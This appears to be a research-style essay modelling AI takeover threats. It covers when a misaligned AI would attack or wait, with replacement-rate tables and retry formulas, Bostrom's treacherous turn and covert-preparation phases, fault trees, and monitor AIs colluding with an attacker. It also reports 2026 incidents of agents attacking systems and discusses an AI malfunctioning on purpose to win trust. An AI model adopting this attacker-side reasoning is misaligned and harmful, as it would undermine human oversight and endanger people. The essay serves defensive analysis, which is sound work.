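The recurrences are better evidence of a tendency that several developers' models share than of one attacker surviving each response. The agent in September was searching for information, the agents in early October were changing software, and Anthropic's models each worked alone on a security exercise. Nothing suggests that they shared a plan, so these were not failed attempts in a single campaign and can't be used to estimate h.

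The incidents can't show whether that habit is weakening either, because the models, tasks and monitoring all changed between them. A fair comparison would put old and new models through the same test under the same monitoring. The closest so far is Anthropic's drop from 80% to 30%, which comes from the company's own simulation. METR has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

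## Whether a misaligned AI would risk failure or wait

The agents that developers caught in 2026 made little effort to hide from people, so their failures gave developers plenty to study. An AI that wanted lasting power might instead behave well until it was likely to succeed. Its developers would then have no failed attempts to study before it tried to take power. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because the developers may replace it before it is ready.

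### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). While the AI is weak it cooperates, and it cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals, so good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence that its goals are good.

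In the opposite outcome, called the "sordid stumble", the AI reveals its bad goals before it can hide them well or win. Other writers associate this idea with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experiments on AIs less intelligent than people to find out when they turn on their creators. Such experiments could catch an AI that turns too early, but an AI that recognised the experiment could wait until it was over.

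People will probably notice something if an AI has bad goals for years before it becomes good at hiding them, but they may not if that period lasts only days.

### Would a failed takeover come first?

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AIs to be very similar to one another, because copying an AI is much cheaper than training a new one and cautious rivals will copy whatever worked. If one AI is secretly misaligned, the others probably are too, and they could all turn on people at once. He therefore doubts that anyone would see a failed attempt before then.

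In the comments on the essay, a critic listed five ways a warning could still come:

- an AI too incompetent to have clear goals does something bad, which shows that better AIs built the same way would deceive people
- a misaligned AI tries to deceive people and bungles it
- a misaligned AI that faces replacement tries a plan it knows is unlikely to work
- a person proves that an AI is misaligned
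- another AI proves it

The critic thought that similarity between AIs would make only the last of these less likely. Hubinger answered that similar AIs would also bungle fewer attacks, because a joint attack is harder to mess up, and would have less reason to attack in desperation, because an AI's replacement would probably share its goals.

Another commenter gave a reason the first attempt might succeed. Taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether it can take over are separate abilities for an AI. Even if all three improve gradually, an AI that learns deception and judgement first will not attack until it expects to win. The commenter compared this to a mutiny, where sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown slowly.

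The critic agreed that the first real takeover attempt might succeed, but expected smaller deceptions before it, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The critic's reason was that people often deceive one another about small things. The other commenter replied that the executive would then shut the AI down, so most AIs would hold back. The exceptions were an AI that used the money to put a copy of itself out of reach, and an AI that had a short-term goal and did not care what happened to it afterwards.

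The critic eventually gave rough estimates. They assume that abilities grow gradually and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs can do each kind of harm:

| Kind of warning | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Minor harm, mostly embarrassment or lost trust | 95% |
| Acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Major damage, such as blowing up a building | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

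Neither side expected a failed takeover, so they disagreed less than it first seemed. Their main disagreement was about whether smaller harms would make people much more careful.

The incidents of 2026 support the critic's point about smaller harms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fit the exception for short-term goals, since they were only trying to pass a test. These incidents are little evidence of what an AI with long-term goals would do, because people would have had nothing to notice if such an AI was waiting.

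### How long an AI can afford to wait

A misaligned AI that waits may not get a better chance, because further training could change its goals or its developers could replace it with a newer model. If it cares about a particular outcome, a successor with different goals may be as bad for it as a failed attack, so it might attack while its odds are still poor. It could instead try to protect its goals from training, but that may be harder than attacking.

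As an illustration, suppose the AI gets only one attempt, and its chance of success is small but doubles every four months, or grows by a factor of about 1.19 each month. Each month there is also a chance r that developers replace it with a model that has different goals. Waiting a month multiplies its overall chance of success by 1.19 × (1 − r), so waiting raises that chance if r is below about 16%.

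The chance can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose instead that the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every four months. If the AI's current chance is s, a month then multiplies it by 1.19/(1 + 0.19s), and waiting pays only while s is below 1 − r/0.159. For an AI that starts with a 1% chance, this gives:

| Monthly chance of replacement | AI attacks when its chance reaches | Months of waiting | Replaced before it attacks | Attacks and fails | Attacks and wins |
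|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 42 | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| 2% | 87% | 38 | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| 5% | 69% | 31 | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 37% | 23 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| 15% | 6% | 10 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 0 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

At 5%, if the AI attacks at all, it wins more than twice as often as it fails. At 20%, it attacks immediately and almost always fails. Replacing models quickly therefore makes this AI less likely to win and makes any attack more likely to serve as a warning.

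In four of the six rows, the most common result is that developers replace the AI without learning that it was misaligned. This is only limited reassurance, because the next model may be misaligned in some other way, and it may start with better odds of taking over if people have come to depend more on AI.

Steady growth in the AI's chance of success is also doubtful. A model that developers have stopped training doesn't get cleverer, so its chance grows only if people give it more access or responsibility. Its chance could fall as defences improve, in which case its best choice would be to attack at once. If the chance doubled only once a year, waiting would be the better choice only when the monthly risk of replacement was below 6%.

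### Allies, rivals and small chances

An AI loses less from replacement if its successor might share its goals. If half of possible successors would continue the same plan, the limit rises from 16% to 32%. If more than 84% would, waiting is the better choice even when developers replace the AI every month. This supports Hubinger's point about desperate attacks, but the critic questioned whether AIs built in similar ways would share the same bad goals. Developers adapt models to different tasks, and even identical AIs could compete if each wanted power for itself.

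A failed attempt may lead to tighter security for every AI, which gives an AI with allies a reason to hold back. Suppose successors that share its goals have a 40% chance of eventually taking over, and a failed attempt now would cut that to 20%. Attacking is worthwhile only if the AI's own chance of success is above 25%. If its failure wouldn't affect the successors, attacking would be worthwhile with any chance of success.

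Rivals have the opposite effect, because an AI may expect another misaligned AI to attack first, fail, and cause security to be tightened for everyone. Suppose this has a 12% chance of happening each month and would ruin the AI's own prospects. Together with a 5% monthly risk of replacement, this makes the total monthly risk 16.4%. That is just over the limit, so the AI would do better to attack immediately than to wait.

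An AI might also value a takeover so much that it would accept a small chance of success. Suppose a takeover is worth 1,000 to it, cooperating with people is worth 5, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. A 1% chance of takeover is worth 10, so the AI would rather attack than never try. But it would do better to wait for higher odds if the risk of replacement is low. If a takeover were worth only 100, the AI would prefer to cooperate until its chance passed 5%. An AI that could get much of what it wants through trade or open bargaining would have less reason to attack.

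### Retrying or waiting

If failures are survivable, the AI can keep trying instead of waiting. In the retry model, each attempt succeeds with probability p and ends the campaign with probability h. Let W be the chance that the AI eventually wins if it makes no attempt this month. Making one attempt changes that chance to p + (1 − p − h)W, which is an improvement whenever

p/(p + h) > W

The AI's chance of passing a stage with unlimited retries is p/(p + h). Suppose W is 40% and p is 1%. If every failure ended the campaign, this chance would be 1%, so the AI should wait. If only one attempt in 200 ended it (h = 0.5%), the chance would be 67%, so the AI should start now. The two choices are equally good when h is 1.5%.

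This makes a lack of detected attempts hard to interpret. The AIs may be well aligned, they may have learned to wait because developers catch almost every attempt, or they may be making many attempts that developers rarely notice.

### Attacks that come too early by mistake

All this assumes that the AI knows its chances of success. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) says that writers on existential risk focus on the best possible AI and neglect the mediocre or buggy ones that come before it. titotal argues that these faulty AIs would attack too early and fail, which could guarantee warning shots.

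An AI with a 5% monthly risk of replacement should wait until its chance of success is 69%. If it overestimates its odds tenfold, it will attack about 13 months too soon, when its real chance is 18%. If many AIs make independent estimates, the first to attack will probably be one of the most overconfident. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. A careful AI could allow for this, as careful bidders do.

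Some people expect any AI with even a 5% chance of taking over the world to reason well about when to attack. Others reply that training may never have taught such an AI to judge risks to its own goals. The hacking agents that committed to a line of attack too early are some evidence for the second view. Copies of one model may also share a mistake and could all attack too early together.

### Who survives a failure

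Whether a failure is survivable depends on what has to survive. It could be the running copy that made the attempt, the model, or the model's goals, which later models may share.

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a copy that fails is always shut down. In 20% of attempts, the developers withdraw the whole model. In 2%, they also manage to keep its goals out of later models. With unlimited retries by whoever is left, the chances of success are:

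- 5% for the copy
- 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, for the model
- 5/(5 + 2), or 71%, for the goals

An attempt that one copy is very unlikely to survive can therefore still be worth making for the sake of its goals. A copy would make such an attempt only if it cared more about achieving those goals than about its own survival. Even if developers respond to a failure by shutting down the copy or withdrawing the model, the goals may still have a good chance of being achieved.

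### When penalties deter

The criminal in the Estonian models weighs the prize against the penalty for getting caught. A penalty can deter an AI only if the AI expects to get caught and cares about the penalty.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100 to it. If it expects to get caught half the time, any penalty worse than losing 20 is enough to deter it. If it expects to get caught only 5% of the time, the penalty has to be worse than losing 200. Threatening to shut it down won't deter it if it doesn't care about being shut down.

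In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful AI outside human control. They think such an AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make people respond to threats. Sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power. They also warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken the fear of getting caught.

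The argument is strongest for an AI that has already escaped. Before escaping, an AI with a long-term goal has good reason to avoid shutdown, which would end its chance of achieving that goal. But the threat of shutdown does little to deter an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month anyway. Frequent replacement therefore partly undermines deterrence.

Developers could instead offer an AI a reward for cooperating. In the example where a takeover is worth 1,000, raising the value of cooperation from 5 to 15 would make a 1% chance of takeover unattractive. The AI would have to believe the offer, though. Better security only requires the AI to recognise that its odds are worse, whatever it values and whether or not it trusts the developers.

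### Would a warning shot change policy?

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* points out that people can still learn from non-existential failures, such as AI takeover attempts that are caught. Soares, citing COVID-19, doubts that people would act on what they learned.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives him some support. It argues that over nine months people ignored nearly all the events that should have served as warnings. The earliest was in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. But people were directing the AI, so the case doesn't show how governments would react to an AI that acted on its own. The essay also suggests that official letters about more recent incidents may be a sign that people are starting to pay attention.

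People more hopeful than Soares reply that governments usually react to events rather than to abstract risks, and that after a visible failure governments would have more than a forecast to act on. Before the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger and enough detail to write rules that might work.

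That is a reason for governments and companies to decide which incidents should trigger which response before a warning comes, while they don't yet know whose model will be to blame. Otherwise they might panic, or ban only the method the AI used. An AI, or a person with something to gain, could also stage a visible failure to mislead people about where the danger lies.

One forecaster says four things must happen for a warning shot to prevent disaster: the warning shot occurs, the people worried about AI have a good plan, they have enough influence to get it adopted, and the plan is enough. The forecaster gives the first a 75% chance. If the other three each had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 9%.

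But the people trying to change policy may get retries too. If there were four warnings, and each independently had a 12.5% chance of leading to a sufficient response, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. Soares's argument implies that the outcomes are not independent, because the same governments would respond to each warning.

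## A superintelligent takeover plan, stage by stage

An AI that waits for better odds can use the time to prepare. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it first makes itself far more intelligent and then gets ready in secret. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the four phases of his takeover scenario:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
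2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI takes over most of this work, and its intelligence grows explosively until it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people.
3. Covert preparation: it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. Overt implementation: it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing the people who could oppose it.

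Bostrom names six abilities that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

### Which failures the plan could survive

The phases form a chain of required stages, but a failure matters much more at some of them than at others:

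| Stage | What a failure might look like | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers improve the seed AI | A training run that brings no gain | Visible but survivable, because researchers expect this and try again |
| The AI improves itself with its developers' approval | A change that makes it worse | Visible but survivable, because they restore the last version |
| The AI improves itself in secret | An odd test score | Usually unnoticed |
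| The AI makes its plan | An idea that it drops | Unnoticed, unless somebody reads its reasoning |
| The AI tries to escape | A blocked connection | Unnoticed if it looks like a bug, but one-shot if developers recognise it and no other copy is free |
| The AI acts openly | People defeat it | One-shot, unless copies survive out of reach |

This sorting is rough because Bostrom's phases are broad and much depends on who is watching. In the early stages, the developers retry for the AI because they want it to improve.

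Some failures could help the plan. In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines an AI that expects its successor to have similar goals. The AI might malfunction on purpose, in a way that leads its engineers to think they have learned something valuable. They would shut it down and then trust the next system more.

In the open phase, the AI can no longer hide what it wants. In Bostrom's scenario, it enters this phase only once it has a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power over all its rivals to achieve complete domination. He says any attempt to stop it would then fail. An AI that misjudged its strength might be unable to try again.

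### A fault tree for the same scenario

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree of a very similar scenario. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND:

- an AI can become superintelligent by improving itself
- people build a seed AI
- containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage
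- people fail to give it safe goals
- it doesn't adopt safe goals on its own
- nobody deters it from acting on its goals

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they think most of the values are too uncertain.

The failure of containment covers most of Bostrom's second and third phases. The AI must first become superintelligent, in a fast "hard" takeoff or a slow "soft" one. Then either nothing contains it or it escapes. Barrett and Baum join takeoff and the failure of superintelligence containment with "or" in one sentence, but their explanation requires "and". If each independently had a 50% chance, the overall chance that containment fails would be 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

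The tree has many OR branches, but they are mostly different scenarios. For example, an AI whose hard takeoff has failed can't choose to have been built as a copy of a human brain, which is another branch. Real retries are most likely at the escape stage, where an AI might try to persuade a guard and later look for a technical flaw. The tree treats escape as one true-or-false condition, so an analyst would have to work out the chance of escape over all tries before entering it. With p = 0.1 and h = 0.001, entering the chance for a single try would give 10% instead of the correct 99%.

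The tree includes more explicit chances for people to try again. In a soft takeoff, developers can use rewards and punishments to correct the AI's goals while it is still learning, but a hard takeoff is by definition too fast for this.

An event tree could show more of what follows a failed escape than a fault tree, which works back from a disaster to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that event trees start from one event and branch according to whether each safety system and human action works. An event tree for a blocked escape could branch on whether anyone noticed the attempt, whether they understood it, and whether they shut down every copy of the AI. If a copy was still running, the AI would return to the start of the tree for another try.

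### Three hidden stages and one open attack

Suppose an AI has to pass three hidden stages: improving itself, escaping, and gathering resources. At each one p is 0.1 and h is 0.001, and it can retry without limit. It then gets a single try at an open attack, with a 0.5 chance of success. By the retry formula, p/(p + h), it passes each hidden stage with probability 0.99, so its overall chance of success is

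0.99³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.49

With one try at each hidden stage, it would be 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000.

Defenders stop the AI before the open attack in only 3% of cases. In the other 97%, it reaches the attack after failing about 27 times on average. So if defenders ever learn that the AI was dangerous, they will almost always learn it from the attack itself.

Defenders can try to make the hidden stages harder (lower p) or to stop the AI more often (raise h):

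| Change at all three hidden stages | AI's chance of success | Hidden attempts in a campaign that reaches the open attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 30 |
| Double h | 0.47 | 29 |
| Halve p | 0.47 | 59 |
| Raise h fiftyfold | 0.15 | 20 |
| Cut p fiftyfold | 0.15 | 1,000 |

Doubling the stopping chance hardly matters because the AI was already very unlikely to be stopped. Halving p has the same small effect because only the ratio of h to p affects the final odds.

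But cutting p also slows the AI down. At one attempt a day, 30 attempts take a month and 1,000 take nearly three years. If the AI can make only 100 attempts per stage, perhaps because its developers will replace it, cutting p fiftyfold lowers its chance of success to 0.3%. Raising h fiftyfold leaves that chance at 15%, because the AI would rarely need all 100 attempts.

The AI can't retry the open stage, so halving its 0.5 chance of success there halves its overall chance of success. To get the same reduction at the hidden stages, defenders would have to raise h about 27-fold.

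### Yudkowsky's first critical try

The open attack gives people only one chance too, because they can't correct their mistake if the AI wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, MIRI, puts this at the centre of his case. He argues that developers must succeed the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says he thinks people are not on course to solve the difficulties in time on the first critical try, though he doesn't claim that any of them would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and "unlimited retries".

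Adler's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this with space travel. A failed landing sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can try again.

Having only one try doesn't by itself make something dangerous. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned. Nobody worries about the sip because the water is so unlikely to be poisoned. Yudkowsky therefore also has to show that developers are likely to fail.

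A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* objects that Yudkowsky mixes up "no opportunity to experiment" with "can't retry if you fail". Engineers can test a rocket's parts before its only launch, and developers can experiment on weaker AIs. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky thinks such experiments won't help much without good theory, because aligning a weak AI is too different from aligning a superintelligence.

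How much developers gain from working with weaker AIs depends on how many of the lessons carry over to the stronger one. Suppose the first critical try has a 50% chance of disaster, and developers learn ten lessons from weaker AIs, each of which would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. If all ten apply to the stronger AI, the risk falls to 17%. If only two do, it falls to 41%. A commenter on *The Problem* thinks three years of work with near-human AIs would make takeover look about three times less likely, which is close to the larger of these two drops.

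Experiments can also teach the AI the wrong lesson. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that an AI punished for misbehaving may learn to behave well or to avoid only the misbehaviour that developers would detect, and that it is unclear which is more likely. If the AI learns to hide its misbehaviour, the developers have fixed the failures they can see and lowered h for the rest.

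The word "first" can be misleading as well, because people can learn from a takeover attempt that fails. In the example above, people survive an attempt 51% of the time. But if ten such AIs each made an independent attempt and people learned nothing in between, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 0.1%.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest if the danger arrives suddenly, in a system unlike any that developers have tested. If AI abilities grow slowly and failures are visible, people get something closer to the retries he says they lack, but only until an AI succeeds in taking over.

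### An AI with too many ways to win

In a later essay, Carlsmith asks why writers on AI risk often assume that a superintelligence would try to take over. He traces the assumption to an extreme case in which the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

If takeover is easy, the AI doesn't have to worry about failure. If there are many ways to take over, rules against particular actions may not stop it. An AI trained never to lie might find a plan that involves no lying, or none that meets its own definition of a lie. If both conditions hold, the AI needs only to prefer ruling the world to whatever it would get by cooperating. Outside this extreme case, it has to weigh its options much more carefully, and Carlsmith admits that his own earlier report on power-seeking was somewhat vague about this.

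He expects ease of takeover and variety of methods usually to occur together, but variety makes takeover easy only if the AI can survive a failure or tell beforehand which method will work. With ten independent methods of open attack, each with a 26% chance of success, an AI that can try them all succeeds 95% of the time. If the first failure ends the campaign, its chance of success is only 26%.

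Carlsmith calls the extreme case "disturbingly plausible" if AI abilities rise very quickly, though he does not assume it will happen. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence would easily escape the best containment available when he wrote. But he doubts that it would face a world like today's, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and people would have used them to improve security.

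### If self-improvement happens unseen

In the worked example, p was the same at every hidden stage, but self-improvement should make later stages easier. Suppose that passing the first stage raises p at the other two from 0.1 to 0.9 and raises the chance of winning the open attack from 0.5 to 0.9. The AI's overall chance of success is then 0.89.

Defenders do better to watch the AI while it still fails often, because each failure is another chance to stop it. Raising h to 0.05 at the self-improvement stage alone lowers the AI's chance of success to 0.60, while raising it to 0.05 at both later hidden stages instead lowers that chance only to 0.80.

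Whether people can see the AI improving depends on how it improves. Barrett and Baum list three ways: using more hardware, developing faster hardware, and writing better software. New chips need factories, which people can inspect, but an AI might improve its software on machines it already uses. If that happened within hours, people might see nothing useful. This case best fits Yudkowsky's argument, because any lessons people had learned would come from a much weaker system.

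The jump in p is also open to doubt. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and people to a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse. If he is right, an AI could improve itself unseen and still need many attempts to get money or computers, which would give defenders more chances to notice it.

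### If first tries nearly always succeed

Suppose instead that the AI has a 0.95 chance of success at every stage, including the open attack. The plan succeeds 81% of the time with no retries, and 95% of the time with unlimited retries at the three hidden stages and h at 0.001. Retries make little difference here, though they raised the weaker AI's chance almost a thousandfold.

Better detection makes little difference either. Raising h to 0.05 lowers this AI's chance of success from 95% to 81%, while the same change lowers the weaker AI's chance from 49% to 15%. An AI that rarely fails leaves few failed attempts to detect, so defenders would have to recognise its successes in time.

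In Carlsmith's extreme case, the AI hardly ever fails, so counting stages and looking for survivable failures helps very little in estimating its odds of success. Calculating the effect of retries is most useful for AIs that are capable enough to attempt a takeover but still make many mistakes.

### If rival AIs help the defender

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* says that a superintelligence would probably reshape the world for its own goals, at least "in the absence of intellectual peers". Other AIs could be those peers. Barrett and Baum call it "AI enforcement" when one or more AIs prevent another from gaining a decisive advantage. The enforcers must be able and motivated to do so.

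*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a country a decisive advantage over rivals with current AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength may depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which an AI can't produce by thinking alone. The same reasoning could apply to a misaligned AI with strong competitors. A country that saw itself falling behind might also sabotage the leading project, which would add to the risks for an AI that depended on that project.

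In the original example, suppose other AIs monitor the hidden stages well enough to raise h to 0.05. The suspect AI's chance of taking over falls from 49% to 15%. If the other AIs also help people resist the open attack, so that it succeeds only 20% of the time, the chance of takeover falls to 6%.

That assumes the helpers stay loyal. Christiano expects AIs to do most of the monitoring of other AIs and much of the work in law enforcement and infrastructure, and he worries that many of them could fail together. If the helpers join the attacker, h stays at 0.001 and the chance of winning the open attack rises to 0.9. With a 20% chance of that happening, the overall chance of takeover is 22%, still well below 49%. With these numbers, the helpers do more harm than good only if the chance that they join the attacker is above about 52%.

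Carlsmith describes other ways AI monitors could fail. A rival AI might stop obeying people for its own reasons, without any agreement with the attacker. One AI's open rebellion could prompt others to join in the hope of sharing the gains. Monitors that reliably report secret attempts might therefore still change sides once an attack looked likely to succeed.

### Hardening society in advance

Making computers harder to break into, or criminals' money harder to hide, would lower an AI's chance of success per try, but this matters much less if the AI can retry. Halving p at the three hidden stages would cut the chance of success to an eighth of its previous value for an AI with only one try, but only from 0.49 to 0.47 for an AI with unlimited retries. Someone who measures how often a single attack fails could therefore conclude that society has become much safer, even though the main effect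 is that attacks take longer.

The delay still helps if people use it. Defenders who gain three years could replace the AI, improve their monitoring or study the failures. If they do nothing, an AI that can keep trying is almost as likely to succeed as it would have been without the delay.

Defenses against the open attack have to be built before it begins, because afterward there may be no time. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would reshape the world if it has no peers and faces no effective safety measures "arranged by humans in advance". Such measures could include backup controls for power and water that people can operate by hand. If they reduce the attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, the AI's overall chance of taking over falls to 24%.

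But an AI that sees these measures could spend longer preparing. Suppose 100 more hidden attempts would let it find ways around the new defences and restore its chance in the open attack to 0.5. At h = 0.001, it has a 90% chance of making all 100 without anyone stopping it, so its overall chance rises back to about 44%. At h = 0.05, it would survive that many attempts less than 1% of the time and would do better to attack with the odds it has. Defences against an open attack are therefore much more useful when people can also detect the AI's preparations for one.

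*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that anyone estimating the overall risk must also check other routes and shared weaknesses. If the AI's best attack has a 50% chance of success and its second-best has 45%, making the best one impossible lowers its overall chance only from 49% to 44%. Backup controls that work against many kinds of attack would help more than a perfect defence against one.

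Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a catastrophe from the failure to recover from it. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why none of them could survive and adapt. If people had a 40% chance of regaining control after a successful open attack, the AI's chance of lasting victory would fall from 49% to 29%. An AI that knew this might attack the means of recovery first, so people would have to keep some of them out of its reach.
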